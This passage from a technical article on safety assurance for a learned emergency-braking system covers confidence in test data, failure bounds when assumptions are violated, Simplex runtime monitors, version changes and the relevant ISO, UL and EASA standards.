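d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty u is 1 before any tests and shrinks as results accumulate. The estimated success rate is b + u/2, which divides the uncertainty equally between success and failure. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution for the true success rate, which the team can use to calculate a 95% interval.

If the team doesn't fully trust the source of a result, it multiplies b and d by its belief in that source and counts the remainder as uncertainty. A team might, for example, require the lower end of the 95% interval for a network's recall to be at least 98% and the uncertainty to be at most 1%.

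In this made-up example, the network passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, and a check of 1,000 labels finds three wrong. The team isn't sure that the test data represent the conditions of use, and sets its belief that they do at 0.99. The formulas then lower the estimated recall to 98.76%, and the lower end of the interval falls below the target:

| Evidence included | Estimated recall | Uncertainty | Lower end of 95% interval |
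|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 99.50% | 0.005% | 99.4% |
| Test results and label check | 99.25% | 0.50% | 98.2% |
| Both, with a belief of 0.99 in the data | 98.76% | 1.50% | 96.3% |

The network still meets the target after the label check, but misses it once doubt about the data is included. Another million tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because a belief of 0.99 in the data leaves at least 1% uncertainty however many tests the network passes. To meet the target with these results, the team would need a belief of about 0.999.

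Nobody can measure whether that belief should be 0.99 or 0.999, so the verdict depends on a judgement that looks like a measurement. An assessor should ask for the result over a range of beliefs. Herd and Burton do this for a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. After accounting for the sample size, the network's calibration and the coverage of the data, they conclude that a safety argument should assume a recall of at most 94%. If the data cover only 90% of the listed combinations of conditions, the lower bound falls to 70%.

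(The interval that Herd and Burton give for the test results alone, 95.6% to 99.1%, is labelled 95%. The formulas give those limits for a 99% interval, and a 95% interval would start at 96.2%. The error is on the cautious side, but it matters to anyone who compares the figures with a target.)

Herd and Burton say that researchers still have to test how well these distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. One reason for caution is that the method treats untrustworthy data as uninformative and splits the uncertainty evenly between success and failure. Data without night scenes are instead biased towards success, because they leave out the conditions in which the network is most likely to fail. The calculation is best used to find the most important weakness in the evidence, which here is the choice of test data.

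### When the assumptions fail

The proof applies only while its assumptions hold, so the safety case has to allow for the times when they don't. Let F be a failure and A the event that all the assumptions hold. By the law of total probability:

P(F) = P(F | A) P(A) + P(F | not A) P(not A)

P(A) and P(F | not A) can't be greater than 1, so replacing both with 1 gives an upper limit:

P(F) ≤ P(F | A) + P(not A)

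The probability of failure is therefore at most the probability of failure when the assumptions hold plus the probability that they don't. If, for one hour of driving, the first term is one in ten million and the second is one in a thousand, the sum is 0.0010001. A proof that made the first term ten times smaller would reduce the sum to 0.00100001, a change of less than one part in ten thousand.

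For comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles, or about one every four million hours at 25 miles an hour. If a team reported only the one-in-ten-million figure, its system would seem safer than human drivers, but the bound for the whole system is 10,000 times higher.

One in a thousand isn't especially pessimistic. If a proof has ten assumptions and each fails in one hour out of 10,000, the probability that at least one fails in a given hour can be as high as one in a thousand. This upper limit holds whether or not the failures are independent.

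The bound is also pessimistic because it counts every violated assumption as a crash. Most hours with an icy road or a dirty lens end without one. If a violation leads to a crash only once in 100 times, the second term falls to one in 100,000. The proof doesn't apply when an assumption is false, so the team has to estimate how often violations lead to crashes from tests under the violated conditions, such as emergency stops on ice.

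The team can also weaken an assumption so that it fails less often. For example, they can allow for weaker braking in the proof, but the car will then drive more cautiously.

### What a monitor can and can't add

A runtime monitor checks whether the assumptions hold during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor supervises a learned controller. When the monitor detects a violation, a simpler, verified controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

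If the monitor catches 99% of violations in time and the system always reaches a safe state, only one violation in 100 still counts towards the bound:

| Arrangement | Bound on failure in one hour |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Monitor catches 99%, and the response always works | 1 in 99,000 |
| Monitor catches 99%, and the response fails once in 100 times | 1 in 50,000 |

The monitor lowers the bound about a hundredfold, which no improvement to the proof could do. But violations of the assumptions that the monitor misses still contribute 100 times as much to the bound as failures that occur while all the assumptions hold.

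The response can fail because the backup controller has assumptions too. If the monitor detects ice but engineers verified the backup controller only for dry roads, switching controllers doesn't restore the guarantee. The response can also come too late. If the monitor detects poor grip only when the car brakes 26 metres from a stopped van, the car can't reach a safe state. For an emergency braking system that assists a human driver, the only possible response may be to switch itself off and warn the driver. That is safe only if the driver notices the warning and can manage without the system.

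Some assumptions are easy to monitor. The car can compare its wheel speed with a satellite reading, time each control step, and use a thermometer to detect when ice is possible. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from nuclear plants, where protection systems enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow instead of sensing the reactor core in detail.

The assumption that the camera network recognises every stopped vehicle is much harder to monitor, because the monitor may also need learned perception and miss the same vehicle. The 99% detection rate can hide this weakness. Suppose that, of 1,000 violations, 990 are rain showers that a simple sensor detects and ten are moments when low sun hides the vehicle ahead. A monitor that detects all the showers but none of the low-sun cases still detects 99% of violations. The bound falls a hundredfold, but if the car copes well with rain,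 the number of crashes hardly changes.

Where a guard has to rely on learned perception, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing the trust placed in it through diverse sensors, several layers of guards that end with a conventional one, and "micro-ODDs", which divide the operating domain into small parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component report "unknown" when its input breaks an assumption or its uncertainty is too high. This helps with fog, which affects the whole image, but less with a grey van that the network mistakes for part of the road, because the network may report high confidence.

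An assessor should ask what evidence supports the claim that a monitor catches 99% of violations. To support it at 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch 299 violations in a row. If violations occur once in a thousand hours, collecting that many on the road would take about 300,000 hours, so a team will usually stage most of them. The team then has to show that the staged violations resemble the real ones.

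False alarms also need a limit. If the monitor raises one false alarm every 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of the resulting abrupt stops leads to a rear-end collision, false alarms cause one collision every 100,000 hours. This risk is as large as the risk from violations the monitor misses.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

Conventional certification assumes that the approved system does not change. Lee and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a supplier updates an AI model outside the control of the system's owner. They are mainly concerned with generative AI, but a carmaker that buys its perception network has the same problem if the supplier can change the network remotely. The safety case should name the exact version of every network, and the car should not run any other version until the team has assessed it.

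*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes keeping each component's stated assumptions and expected properties under version control, together with the model, its training data, the operating domain and the evidence from operation. A team can then see which parts of the case a change affects:

| Change | What the team has to check again | What it can usually keep |
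|---|---|---|
| Retraining the perception network | The proof, the network's error bounds, the monitor's detection rate and the driving record | Brake measurements and the specification |
| A new or moved camera | The image generator, the error bounds and the point from which the car measures distance | Brake measurements |
| A wider ODD, such as higher speeds or rain | The hazards, starting states, braking range, image generator and specification | Results for the old conditions, if the system hasn't changed |
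| A changed environment, such as a new type of vehicle on the road | The hazards, training data, image generator and assumptions about other road users | The proof as a statement about the old model |

Retraining is easy to notice because an engineer has to do it. A change in the environment requires no action by the company and leaves the proof correct for the model, so the team will notice it only if someone looks. The team should therefore record each monitor alarm, near miss and complaint in the safety case as a new doubt about a particular claim. The top claim then counts as unsupported until someone investigates the doubt, which gives the team a reason to do so quickly.

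The team also has to revisit old refutations. The objection about weak brakes failed because the ODD excluded worn tyres. If the company later drops that restriction, the objection becomes valid again, even though the brakes and the model haven't changed. The records of refuted defeaters make such cases easy to find if each record states the facts its refutation relied on.

A company can limit the harm from remaining errors by starting with a small fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failure. If conventional assurance also gives 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults, they calculate that n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Ten thousand hours of failure-free testing could then support 100,000 hours of use in the first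 year, and the experience from that year could support a larger fleet.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this calculation may not apply to systems with learned components, because the 95% comes from methods that depend on understanding how the system works. Retraining also undermines the driving record, so a company that updates its network every month would struggle to use the calculation to justify the larger fleet.

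### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 21448, published in 2022, teams search for the conditions that trigger hazards without a malfunction, judge the remaining risk against acceptance criteria, and continue monitoring after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including datasets, the assurance argument and measures during operation. As a publicly available specification, it has lower status than a full international standard.

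UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a safety case for autonomous products. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds in use. For the braking system, one indicator could be the share of distance estimates in real use whose error exceeds the bound in the proof. The standard is for products that operate without human supervision, so it does not cover a braking system that assists a driver, but the team can still use such indicators.

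In aviation, the European regulator EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA expects applicants to define the operating domain of the learned component as well as that of the aircraft. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Its first version covers only models that finish training before they enter service.

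A team can follow any of these documents and still have a poor environment model, because the documents mostly govern process and leave the team to justify its numbers. A certificate of compliance therefore belongs in the safety case as evidence of how the team worked. The claim that the real car brakes at least as hard as the modelled one still needs brake tests.
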